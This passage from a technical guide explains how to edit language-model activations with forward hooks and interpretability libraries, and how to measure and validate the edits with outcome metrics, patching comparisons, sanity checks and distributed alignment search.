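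Sparse coding instead looks for a good approximation that uses only a few directions, often with no negative coefficients. *Verbalizable Representations* uses gradient pursuit, which adds directions step by step, choosing ones that match the part of the activation not yet explained. On the small example, this kind of procedure would start with a, which has the largest inner product, and then add d to reach 3a + d. Since 2.25a + 1.25b is just as sparse and exact, the answer depends partly on the algorithm. On real activations, the researchers typically allowed up to 25 J-lens vectors, which accounted for at most 10% of the variance. An edit to these coordinates therefore has to leave a large remainder of the activation unchanged.

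Inner products are still useful for ranking tokens. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) interprets each direction in two ways. It uses sparse coding to find a small set of J-lens vectors that reconstructs the direction, and inner products to list the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. The ranked list tends to be more redundant than the sparse set because tokens with similar J-lens vectors get similar scores.

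The same overlap affects edits that add a vector. Adding a to x raises the inner product with a by 1, but it also raises the inner product with b by 0.6. Adding (1, −0.75) instead raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. J-lens vectors are gradients, so pushing along one token's vector also raises other tokens with similar vectors. Gu and colleagues tested this using the exact Jacobian at each activation instead of an average. When they moved activations a short way along a token's gradient, that token's logit gained more than any other in 56% of cases in SmolLM3-3B and 79% in OLMo3-7B. Along directions computed with the pseudoinverse of the Jacobian, the figures were 98% and nearly 100%. These directions take much more compute because each activation requires a new Jacobian, whereas a J-lens vector needs no further computation once the lens is fitted. *The Information Geometry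 of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for probes, with a steering method that changes the target concept while disturbing others as little as possible.

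## Running the edited forward pass with hooks

An edit in a learned basis is a short calculation on one vector, but it has to happen after the model computes the activation and before later layers use it. The experimenter can do this with a forward hook, a function attached to one module of the model, such as a block (one layer's attention and MLP together). PyTorch, the library in which most open language models run, calls the hook each time that module finishes and passes it the module's output. If the hook returns a value, the rest of the model uses that value instead of the original output, and if it returns nothing, the model uses the original output.

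### One edited run

To bring in a value from another prompt, the experimenter:

1. runs the model on the source prompt and stores the activation at the chosen site
2. registers a hook on the module that produces this activation
3. runs the base prompt, during which the hook edits the site
4. lets the later layers recompute from the edited activation
5. reads the logits and compares them with those of an unedited base run
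6. removes the hook.

Ablation to zero and steering need no source run, so they start at step 2. The code below performs all six steps for a single direction `d`. It replaces the base activation's coordinate along `d` with the source activation's and leaves the component orthogonal to `d` unchanged.

```python
block = model.model.layers[12]     # site: residual stream after block 12
pos = 7                            # at token 7, counting from 0
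d = direction / direction.norm()   # direction to edit, scaled to length 1
stored = {}

def stream(output):                # some blocks return a tuple
    return output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output

def save(module, args, output):
    stored["h"] = stream(output)[:, pos].clone()

def edit(module, args, output):
    h = stream(output).clone()
    gap = (stored["h"] - h[:, pos]) @ d   # source minus base coordinate
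    h[:, pos] += gap[:, None] * d
    return (h, *output[1:]) if isinstance(output, tuple) else h

with torch.no_grad():
    base_logits = model(**base).logits[:, -1]

    handle = block.register_forward_hook(save)    # step 1
    model(**source)
    handle.remove()

    handle = block.register_forward_hook(edit)    # step 2
    try:
        edited_logits = model(**base).logits[:, -1]   # steps 3 to 5
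    finally:
        handle.remove()                           # step 6, even after a crash
```

### Three libraries

Several libraries wrap this procedure, and they differ mainly in how the user specifies an edit.

TransformerLens gives every site a name. For example, `blocks.12.hook_in` is the residual stream entering block 12, and `blocks.12.hook_out` is the one leaving it (TransformerLens, *TransformerBridge Model Structure*). `run_with_cache` stores all activations from a run, while `run_with_hooks` adds hooks for a single run and removes them afterwards by default (TransformerLens, *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*). Older versions reimplemented each architecture, so any difference from the original was a possible source of bugs. Version 3.0 instead wraps the original Hugging Face model. It supported 48 architectures when *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced it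 in April.

Older versions of TransformerLens folded normalization weights into neighbouring layers and centred other weights when loading a model. TransformerLens now does this only on request, through `enable_compatibility_mode`. The processing changes the coordinates of the activations, so a saved direction fitted under one setting may be wrong under the other.

NNsight (version 0.8.4, November 2026) lets the user edit activations without registering hooks. A single line inside a `trace` block, such as `model.transformer.h[0].output[:] = 0`, makes the edit. The library can also edit individual generation steps, run several prompts in one pass with separate edits, and take gradients with respect to an activation. Adding `remote=True` sends the same code to NDIF, a service that hosts models too large for the user's machine. The main constraint is that the code has to access modules in the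 order they run, and NNsight's best-practices guide includes an example of getting this wrong.

The *pyvene* library (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) represents an edit as a small dictionary that lists the layer, the component and the type of intervention. Users can save and share this dictionary with the model. Of the three libraries, pyvene has the most built-in support for learned bases, including interchange on chosen dimensions and rotations trained by gradient descent. It can also combine activations from several source runs. In one example, the base prompt is "The capital of Spain is", and the edit inserts the activation at "language" from a prompt about the language of Spain and the activation at "Italy" from a prompt about the capital of Italy. "Italian" is then among the model's top five tokens. The package page, *A Library for Understanding and Improving PyTorch Models via Interventions*,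 lists version 0.1.8.

### Where and when to edit

In the residual stream, the output of one block is the input of the next, so editing after block 11 is the same as editing before block 12. The numbering still causes mistakes. For example, Hugging Face's list of hidden states begins with the embeddings, so entry 12 is the output of block 11 when both counts start at 0.

Editing the output of attention or the MLP before the model adds it to the residual stream is a different intervention, because it changes what that component adds but keeps what earlier layers added. The TransformerLens page on model structure lists `attn.hook_out` both as attention's output, Attn(h), and as the residual stream after attention, h + Attn(h). To find out which it is in a given model, the user can check whether the block's input, `attn.hook_out` and the MLP's output add up to the block's output. In most models,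 they do only if `attn.hook_out` is Attn(h).

The right layer depends on when the model writes the information and when it uses it. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied prompts that list sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and end with a new sentence for the model to label. Their outcome measure, the margin, is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other one. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing one example sentence with a sentence of the opposite class lowered the margin by 0.23 nats. They then transferred only the keys and values at the label tokens from the changed prompt, in one band of layers at a time:

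| Layers | Change in margin (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0–6 | −0.02 |
| 7–13 | −0.15 |
| 14–20 | −0.15 |
| 21–27 | −0.04 |

Editing only layer 3 or layer 25 would have had almost no effect. Gao and Gao's explanation is that the early layers have not yet moved information about the sentence's class to its label, and that by the late layers the model has already retrieved it.

The choice of which positions to edit also affects the result. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses pairs of movie reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the layer 2 activation at either word alone moved the answer about half as far as copying the layer's activations at every position, because the other word's activation still came from the base run.

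An edit can also cover a band of layers. This helps with removals, because a later layer may write the content back after a single removal. Additions accumulate in the residual stream, so adding the same vector at ten layers puts in roughly ten times as much of it. Even at the same total dose, spreading an addition over several layers can have a different effect from making it at one layer. In SmolLM3-3B, Gao and Gao measured an effect of 0.56 nats when they spread the dose over four layers and 0.37 nats when they added it at a single layer. When they doubled the dose, the effect rose to 0.69 nats for the spread addition and fell to 0.20 nats for the single-layer one.

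After a single edit, later layers run normally and can restore the coordinate's original value. Holding the coordinate at its new value in every later layer shows what happens when they can't. Gao and Gao instead held downstream components at their unedited values while editing upstream, to trace the path of the effect. In Qwen3-4B, they replaced the outputs of two attention heads with those the heads produce when the new sentence belongs to the other class, and the margin fell by 0.53 nats. It fell by only 0.04 nats when they also held the attention outputs of layers 24–35 fixed, and by 0.66 when they instead held the MLPs of layers 30–35 fixed. Nearly all of the effect therefore passed through later attention layers.

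When a model generates text, the experimenter also has to decide whether to edit only the prompt or the new tokens as well. An edit to the prompt still influences the generated text, because new tokens attend to the edited positions. Wu and colleagues instead edited during generation, adding the embedding of "happy" or "sad" to the MLP outputs of all layers at every step of a small story-writing model. In a pipeline with several stages, most of the effect may come from one stage. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) steered a vision-language model that first examines photographs of earthquake-damaged buildings and then reasons about a safety rating. Adding a direction associated with fear raised the share of unsafe buildings that the model flagged from 27.0% to 75.7%, and editing only the first stage recovered 94.4% of the effect.

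### Editing through a sparse autoencoder

Edits in an SAE basis have to deal with the SAE's reconstruction error, written here as ε:

x = W_dec f + b_pre + ε

Suppose the experimenter changes the coordinates from f to f′. One option is to decode f′ and substitute the result for the activation:

x′ = W_dec f′ + b_pre

The other is to decode only the change and add it to the original activation:

x′ = x + W_dec (f′ − f) = W_dec f′ + b_pre + ε

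The two results differ by ε, the part of x that the SAE failed to reconstruct, because substitution deletes ε as well as making the intended edit. If f′ = f, there is no edit to make, and adding the change returns x exactly. Substitution still returns x̂, which usually changes the logits.

The deleted part can be large. If an SAE explains 90% of the variance, the error is typically about √0.1 ≈ 0.32 times as long as the mean-centered activation, which may well exceed the change from editing one feature. With J-lens vectors, substitution would delete at least 90% of the variance, because the sparse sets described earlier accounted for at most 10%.

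Adding the decoded change is therefore the better default, but it leaves the reconstruction error in place. That error may contain part of the concept, so setting a feature to zero does not guarantee that the concept is gone. Researchers who deliberately substitute the reconstruction, for example to study how much an SAE preserves, should compare the edited run with a run that uses the unedited reconstruction x̂, not with the ordinary base run.

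### Failures that raise no error

The simplest failure is a hook that never runs. The experimenter may have attached it to a module that the forward pass skips, or to a hook point that is off by default, such as `hook_mlp_in` in TransformerLens. The edited logits then exactly equal the base logits, which almost never happens when an edit is applied. A counter inside the hook shows whether it ran.

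If the counter goes up but the logits are still identical, the hook probably computes a new activation without returning it. PyTorch and TransformerLens both leave the output unchanged when a hook returns nothing. A related mistake is using `output[0]` on a module that returns a plain tensor. In GPT-2, according to NNsight's documentation, the attention module returns a tuple, so `output[0]` is correct there. A block returns a plain tensor, so `output[0]` selects the first prompt in the batch and only that prompt's answer changes.

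Hooks can also run too often. A hook that isn't removed keeps editing later runs, so a second base run no longer matches the first. Recurrent models call the same module once per time step, so an ordinary hook edits every step. Wu and colleagues count the steps and edit only at the chosen one.

Position errors are harder to notice because the edit still has an effect, but in the wrong place. By default, TransformerLens puts a start-of-text token before the prompt, even for models trained without one, and according to its documentation this causes most off-by-one errors. In a batch of prompts with different lengths, padding on the left moves the shorter prompts' tokens to higher positions, so the measured effect depends on which prompts share the batch. Counting from 0 also causes mistakes. A comment in Wu and colleagues' example code calls index 3 the third token, but it is the fourth, as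 another example in the same paper correctly has it. Printing the token at the edited position catches all of these errors.

During generation, most software caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. If the cache comes from an unedited run, tokens generated after the experimenter registers the hook still attend to unedited keys and values, so the edit looks weaker than it is. If the cache comes from an edited run, the edit still affects new tokens after the experimenter removes the hook. Caching also changes the hook's input, since every step after the first passes it a single position. A slice such as `h[:, 7:8]` is then empty and the edit does nothing, while `h[:, -1]` edits each new token. The experimenter can detect these errors by repeating the run with caching turned off and comparing the logits, which should agree up to rounding if the hook targets the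 same tokens in both runs.

Low numerical precision can erase a small edit. The common format bfloat16 keeps about eight significant binary digits, so between 64 and 128 it can represent only multiples of 0.5. Adding 0.2 to an entry of 100 therefore gives 100. The loss is greatest in the few residual stream dimensions that take extreme values. If the effect stays at zero or moves in jumps as the experimenter slowly increases the edit's strength, rounding may be the cause. The experimenter can check by rerunning a sample of prompts in 32-bit precision, which is the TransformerLens default.

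A hook that works correctly can still insert the wrong content. In one test, Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of some attention heads with those from the next prompt in their dataset, which they intended as a neutral reference. But the dataset stored the same sentences several times with different labels, and in one set of prompts the next entry was the same prompt with its labels exchanged. The "neutral" values therefore pushed the model towards the opposite answer. After Gao and Gao corrected the reference, one result reversed and another value went from +0.49 to −0.28 nats. Reading the two prompts side by side would have revealed this error, which no test of the hook would have caught.

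### Checks with a known result

The experimenter knows in advance what two checks should show. The first is the empty edit, which replaces the activation with itself or adds zero to it. It should leave every logit unchanged, apart from rounding error if the code converts the activation to coordinates and back. This check catches many indexing errors, as well as code that replaces the activation with its reconstruction. But it also passes when the hook never runs, so a second check is needed that fails in that case.

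The second check copies the residual stream at every position of one layer from the source run into the base run. The logits must then be those of the source run. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove this for any pair of prompts with the same length, aligned positions and the same padding. Let H be the residual stream at all positions after layer ℓ. The later layers compute the logits as

logits = g(H, s)

where s stands for everything else they use, namely the weights, the position indices and the attention mask. In the source run, the logits are g(H_source, s). In the edited run, the early layers produce H_base, the hook replaces it with H_source, and s is the same because the prompts line up. The logits are therefore g(H_source, s) again.

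The proof requires that later blocks read only the output of the block before them, so it does not cover models with a shortcut from early layers to late ones. It also assumes deterministic runs, without dropout. In a smaller version for the next token alone, the experimenter copies only the last block's output at the last position. With a complete orthonormal basis, swapping all coordinates at all positions must give the same result as copying the vectors, so this comparison also tests the basis code.

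Copying activations at only some positions is not guaranteed to reproduce exactly 100% of the difference between the two prompts, and can produce more. In Pythia-410m, Tanyel and Ayvaz copied the activations at the adjective and the verb of a movie review and got 120.3% of that difference at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15. Copying whole activations at a site is still a useful reference for learned edits there.

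The complete-layer copy succeeds at every layer of every model that meets the conditions, including one with random weights, so it is a good test of the code but no evidence about the model. An experiment can have this property unintentionally. One by Gao and Gao is an example, although its result looks like strong evidence that the model stores the answer at the label tokens. They exchanged "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, which reversed the correct answer. They then ran the original prompt but took the keys and values at the label tokens from the exchanged version, at every layer. This reproduced the full effect of the exchange in all three models they studied, lowering the margin by 7.18 nats in Qwen, 5.55 in SmolLM3 and 4.92 in Llama.

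The transfer had to succeed. The two prompts differ only at the label tokens, so every other position starts with the same vector in both. Suppose these other positions still match the exchanged prompt at the start of some layer. Attention at each of them combines its own query with keys and values from all positions up to it. The query and the keys and values from non-label positions match by assumption, and those from label tokens match because the experimenter put them there. The attention output therefore matches, and so does the MLP output, which depends only on its own position. By induction, the match continues through every layer to the final position, where the model gives its answer. A reviewer pointed this out to Gao and Gao and confirmed it on random transformers.

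A transfer experiment is informative when the transfer could have failed. In SmolLM3, transferring only the keys and values from layers 21–29 produced 2.94 of the 5.55 nats. In Qwen, transferring the values of the eight attention heads most selective for matching labels lowered the margin by 2.16, while transferring their keys raised it by 0.56. This is evidence that the model reads the label's identity from the values in the upper layers. In Darade and Thorat's digit-extraction study, transferring the D position's keys and values at all layers between two prompts that differ only in D has to switch the answer, so the more informative result is that changes to N and B had no effect.

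An edit can also come so late that it bypasses the computation under study. In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) trained one-layer transformers on interleaved bracket sequences, which require the model to track the depth, or number of open brackets, for each bracket type. Singh used a probe to find a direction for this depth, removed it from the final activations, and passed the result to the output head without rerunning the transformer. The share of sequences the model got entirely right fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions did not lower it.

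Removing a unit direction w from a final activation h changes the input to output unit j by

−(w · h)(u_j · w)

where u_j is that unit's weight vector. The experiment therefore shows that the output head uses the depth direction, which is a real causal result with a useful control. It does not support Singh's broader conclusion that the representation is necessary for the model's internal computation, because that computation had already finished. A hook on the output of the only block would have given the same result, since just the output head comes after it. To test how the model calculates depth, one would have to edit the embeddings or something inside the block and let the rest run, and Singh names mid-network intervention as the next step.

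## Choosing the outcome measure and the comparison runs

Once the hook works, the experimenter must reduce tens of thousands of logits to one number and choose which runs to compare. Either choice can change the conclusion. Most current advice on both goes back to two papers on activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) reports experiments comparing measures and ways of corrupting a prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives advice based on its authors' experience with the technique. Later work supports most of both papers' advice but gives more reason to doubt any single score.

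### What to measure

The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Researchers then compute one or more of these:

- the logit difference between two answers, z_a − z_b, which equals log p(a) − log p(b)
- the log probability of the right answer, log p(a)
- top-1 or top-5 success, the share of prompts on which the right answer has the highest logit or one of the five highest
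- the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ_j p(j) log(p(j) / q(j)), which is 0 if the unedited distribution p and the edited distribution q are identical
- a grade that a person or another model gives to text written by the edited model.

Both papers recommend the logit difference as the main measure. It doesn't change when something raises both answers' logits equally. In a comparison of "Mary" and "John", for example, it excludes the effect of an attention head that boosts every name equally. It also suits transformers because their components add their contributions to the residual stream. A component that adds 2 to one answer's logit changes the logit difference by 2 whatever the starting logits, while that answer's probability may rise by 1 percentage point or by 40.

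Suppose a model has only two possible answers, "8" and "6", and an edit lowers the logit difference by 2 on each of three prompts:

| Logit difference | Probability of "8" | Log probability of "8" | Top answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 → 6 | 99.97% → 99.75% | −0.0003 → −0.0025 | "8" → "8" | 0.001 |
| 1 → −1 | 73.1% → 26.9% | −0.31 → −1.31 | "8" → "6" | 0.46 |
| −4 → −6 | 1.8% → 0.25% | −4.02 → −6.00 | "6" → "6" | 0.02 |

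On the prompt that starts at a logit difference of 8, the log probability is already close to its maximum of 0 and barely moves while the model stays confident. The top answer changes only when the logit difference crosses zero, so an edit a tenth as strong would change it on a prompt that starts at 0.1. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise against using success rates to search for components that each contribute a little, but consider them reasonable for confirming a finished hypothesis.

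Researchers who measure probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda looked for two such attention heads in GPT-2 small by restoring one head at a time in runs on corrupted prompts. The right name had an average probability of 0.03 in those runs, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 0.03. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, which was too little to meet their detection threshold, but they detected both heads with the logit difference. When they used a stronger corruption that reduced the probability to 0.0005, they missed both heads with probability and still found both with the logit difference.

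The logit difference also has a weakness, because it rises if the wrong answer becomes less likely. Suppose it is 4 in the original run and −4 in the corrupted run, and an edit does so much damage that all 50,000 tokens get the same logit. The difference is then 0, halfway back to its original value, even though the probability of the right answer is 0.002%. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers' log probabilities separately and computing several measures, since each extra measure takes almost no compute once the model has run.

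Some tasks have more than one right or wrong answer. For example, any later year correctly completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", so *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all valid endings and subtracts those of the invalid ones. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the model picks one of ten confidence levels, and the measure is the logit of its original choice minus the mean logit of the other nine. For answers longer than one token, *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) sums the log probability of each token given the ones before it, because scoring only the first token could treat two different numbers as the same answer.

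Grading generated text suits behaviour that has no fixed answer, such as politeness. It is noisier than the other measures because both the sampling and the grader add variation. The grader should not be told which run produced a passage, and should score fluency separately because steering can reduce it.

### Normalising by the total effect

An effect of 2 logits is large if replacing the whole input changes the outcome by 3, and small if it changes it by 20. Researchers therefore often divide by the total effect, which is the change from the base run to the source run. If F is the outcome,

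normalised effect = (F_edited − F_base) / (F_source − F_base)

At 0%, the edit leaves the outcome at its base value, and at 100%, it moves the outcome to its source value. A negative percentage means the edit moves the outcome away from the source value.

A result above 100% means the edit overshot, not that it isolated the content better. An edited run mixes activations from two inputs, and the unedited part may normally push the output the other way. Even copying whole activations can overshoot, as with the 120.3% result at two words of a movie review, and directions trained to produce a large effect often do. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) scores recovery by its distance from 100%, so 150% counts the same as 50%. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the components behind a behaviour, reports one score that rewards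 higher performance and another that penalises any departure from the full model.

Percentages from different papers may not be comparable because papers calculate them differently. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the base run, −4 in the source run and 0 after the edit. The normalised effect is 50%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, divide the edited value by the unedited one, which gives 0%. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports the fractional decrease, which is 100%. On that scale a complete reversal is 200%, so a figure above 100% does not necessarily mean that the edit overshot the source value.

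Dividing the edit's mean effect by the mean total effect is a safer summary than averaging the percentages for each prompt, because prompts with tiny total effects can dominate that average. Suppose the total effects on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the edit's effects are 2 and 0.2. The ratio of means is 54%, but the average of the two percentages (50% and 200%) is 125%. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The ratio of means should still be reported with the spread across prompts and a rule, fixed in advance, for excluding prompts with tiny total effects.

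### Restoring and corrupting

The total effect depends on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" traces how the model handles the landmark, while copying them from an Italian translation traces how it handles the language. Neither pair tests the computation that its two prompts share.

Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its token embeddings instead of changing its words. Zhang and Nanda found that this can disrupt the model more generally. In GPT-2 small, the heads that copy the right name normally give it 0.58 of their attention. With noise, they split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21), and restoring the heads that normally guide them recovered only about half of the logit difference. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names instead, the same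 restoration recovered all of the difference. They recommend replacing words wherever possible.

With a clean prompt and a corrupted one, the experimenter can copy values between the two runs in either direction. Restoring copies a clean value into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Corrupting copies a corrupted value into the clean run to test whether the clean value it replaces is necessary for the behaviour.

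Suppose components A and B feed a component C, which determines the output. A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The normalised effects of changing A alone are:

| Edit | C = A AND B | C = A OR B | C = A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore A in the corrupted run | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Corrupt A in the clean run | 100% | 0% | 50% |

In the AND case, restoring A does nothing because B is still 0, so an experimenter who only restores would wrongly conclude that A plays no part. In the OR case, corrupting A does nothing because B is still 1. A model may have this kind of redundancy even if only one component is normally active. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that take over when an experimenter disables another head. In one study they cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the measured drop would be only about 30% of the disabled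 head's effect.

Showing that a component is sufficient also reveals little about where in the model the computation happens. In Heimersheim and Nanda's made-up circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's clean output is enough to bring back "Prize", because that output already combines both words. But corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour.

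Zhang and Nanda tested only restoring and left the comparison with corrupting to others. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, proved that searches by corrupting find all parts of AND combinations but not of OR combinations, and that searches by restoring do the reverse. They then ran both searches in GPT-2 small and classified connections by which search had found them. OR connections mostly came from heads with the same function, and AND connections mostly from heads with different functions, which fits the theory. Removing a single OR connection had little effect, but this is weaker support because the classification already relied on that kind of test.

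Li and colleagues applied both requirements when selecting attention heads through which the counts of two symbols in a prompt affect Pythia-410M's choice between two answers. They scored each set of heads on how much of the effect disappeared when they set the heads' outputs to zero, and on how well substituting mean outputs from the opposite count reproduced the effect, with this second score averaged over both directions. With one ordering of the symbols, a single head scored 0.906 for removal and 0.974 for recovery. With another, twelve heads reached only 0.655 and 0.759.

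An explanation can pass both tests without being the only one that does. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal of harmful requests as an example. An edit that changes how often a model refuses supports a claim about the edit's effect on the tested prompts, but it doesn't show that the edited site is the refusal mechanism.

### How far to trust a single score

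Many patching studies aim to find a circuit, a set of components and connections that accounts for a behaviour. Researchers test a circuit by replacing everything outside it and checking how well the model still performs. The resulting score depends on the replacement method as well as the circuit. A published circuit for the Mary-and-John task originally scored 87%. When Miller and colleagues repeated the test, the score rose if they replaced individual connections instead of whole components, and fell if they used activations from another prompt instead of averages. One reasonable version of the test gave a median score well over 100%.

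Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether such scores at least pick the better of two circuits of equal size. They defined the better circuit as the one that more often gave the full model's answer on new prompts. For circuits found by four automatic search methods, the KL divergence ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. The logit difference and the probability difference also misranked some pairs.

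Some disagreement is unavoidable because matching answers is a threshold measure and the KL divergence is not. In a separate test on circuits that Geng and colleagues built by altering published ones, the wrong choice lowered agreement by only 1 to 4 percentage points on average when the replacement values came from other prompts. With zeros as replacements, the share of pairs with a wrong choice on a task about comparing years rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the average loss of agreement was 25.5 points. Researchers can still search with a continuous measure, but they should also check the final choice against the model's actual answers.

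### Outcomes that should stay the same

An edit that changes "spider" to "ant" should change the number of legs the model gives but not its answer to an unrelated question. Experimenters should choose some outcomes that the edit should not affect before running it, because measuring only the target outcome cannot show what else changed. These can include other facts about the same subject, answers to unrelated prompts, and the KL divergence between the model's predictions on ordinary text with and without the edit.

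RAVEL, a benchmark built on facts about entities such as cities, also scores edits on whether they leave an entity's other attributes unchanged. Copying a whole activation can score 100% on the target attribute, but Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that it should fail this second test because it brings the other attributes along.

A statistically insignificant result is weak evidence of no change, especially with few prompts. A better test is to set a tolerance beforehand, say 5% of the total effect, and check that the whole confidence interval for the change lies within it.

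### Held-out prompts and intervals

Most experiments try many layers, strengths or numbers of coordinates (k). Trying 32 layers at 8 strengths gives 256 settings. If none has a real effect, about 13 will pass a significance test at the 5% level, and if the settings are also independent, the largest measured effect will average about 2.8 standard errors above zero. Reporting the best setting's effect on the same prompts used to choose it therefore exaggerates the effect.

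The remedy is to make every choice on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another. Geng and colleagues used 100 prompts for scoring and a separate 100 for testing. A harder test is to measure the effect on a different type of prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends. Li and colleagues chose eight heads using only prompts made of symbols, then set those heads to zero on English prompts where the model had to judge which of two claims had more supporting reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they zeroed random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

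Prompts that share a template, or several texts sampled from one prompt, are not independent. If m prompts share each template and their effects have a correlation ρ within it, the variance of the mean grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 templates, 50 prompts from each and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 10.8, so 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 93 independent ones. A bootstrap can account for this. The experimenter draws whole templates at random with replacement, recomputes the effect, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. To compare two edits, the experimenter should use the same draws for both. Tanyel and Ayvaz also test each pair of prompts with base and source exchanged, and they always draw the two versions together.

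Rerunning the same prompt adds no information about other prompts. Li and colleagues gave no interval for variation across prompts in three of the four symbol orderings they studied, because each count in those orderings had only one possible prompt.

A report should also state how many sites the experimenter searched, even if it shows only the best. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared effects at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region and controlled the false discovery rate. Li and colleagues repeated their entire search 99 times with permuted labels to see how good a result it could find by chance. They obtained p = 0.01, the smallest value that 99 repetitions allow.

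## Swapping in values from another run

Whole-state patching, the simplest way to bring in a value from another run, replaces the base run's activation h_b at a site with the source run's activation h_s. It needs no training, but it replaces everything the activation holds at once. If the answer changes, the experimenter learns that something at the site matters, but not which part.

A subspace interchange moves only part of the activation. The experimenter chooses k directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, makes them the columns of a matrix P, and replaces h_b by

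h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

Here Pᵀ(h_s − h_b) gives the difference between the two runs along each of the k directions, and multiplying by P converts those differences back into an activation-space vector. The rest of the activation keeps its base value. This is the edit in the hook code shown earlier when k = 1, and it becomes whole-state patching when there are as many directions as dimensions, because PPᵀ is then the identity matrix.

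The directions can come from principal components or a difference of means. Researchers with a specific hypothesis often train the directions instead, so that the swap changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. Swapping along trained directions often has a larger effect than swapping along untrained ones, and in many cases a larger effect than swapping the whole activation. The main dispute about this technique is whether these larger effects make trained directions better evidence.

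### Matching a network to an algorithm

The usual training method comes from causal abstraction, in which a hypothesis about a network takes the form of a high-level causal model. This is a small algorithm with named intermediate variables. The experimenter matches each variable to a part of the network and then intervenes on both. If N is the network, A the algorithm, and τ the translation from network states to the algorithm's values, the match is exact when

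τ(N_{I←i}(x)) = A_{τ(I←i)}(τ(x))

for every input x and every intervention that sets I to i. In words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its inputs are 0 for false and 1 for true, and it has two hidden units:

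h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

It answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. The proposed algorithm stores p in one variable and q in another, so a natural guess is that h₁ holds p and h₂ holds q.

In this example, the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). In the algorithm, copying p from the source gives "true and true", which is true. In the network, the hidden units are (−0.34, 0.94) in the base run and (0.60, 1.28) in the source run. Copying h₁ from the source gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network still outputs "false" and the guess fails.

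However, the hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate and reapply the rotation, we get (0.60, 1.28). This adds up to 1.88, and the network answers "true". The network does implement the algorithm, but in a basis that isn't aligned with its units.

### Distributed alignment search

Nobody knows the right rotation in a real network, so Geiger and colleagues train it. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), works as follows:

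1. The experimenter writes down the algorithm and picks the variable to look for.
2. For a base input and a source input, the experimenter runs the algorithm on the base input with this variable set to its source value. The result is the counterfactual label.
3. The experimenter picks a site and a number of coordinates k, and starts from a random orthogonal matrix R.
4. The network runs on both inputs. The code multiplies each activation by R, copies the first k coordinates from source to base, multiplies the result by Rᵀ and lets the later layers run.
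5. The loss is the cross-entropy, −log p(counterfactual label), averaged over many pairs. Gradient descent changes R to lower this loss and leaves the network's weights alone.
6. After training, the experimenter computes the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

The first k rows of the trained R are the columns of P in the subspace interchange. The method can also train separate groups of coordinates for several variables at once.

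Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to a small feed-forward network that takes four objects and outputs whether (w = x) = (y = z). They asked whether the network computes the two inner equalities as intermediate steps. In the first layer, the best rotation reached an IIA of 100%, while the best match to groups of raw neurons reached 73%. An alternative algorithm that stores the identity of the first object scored about 50%, which is chance. These figures are for the training data and the best of three runs, so they are somewhat inflated.

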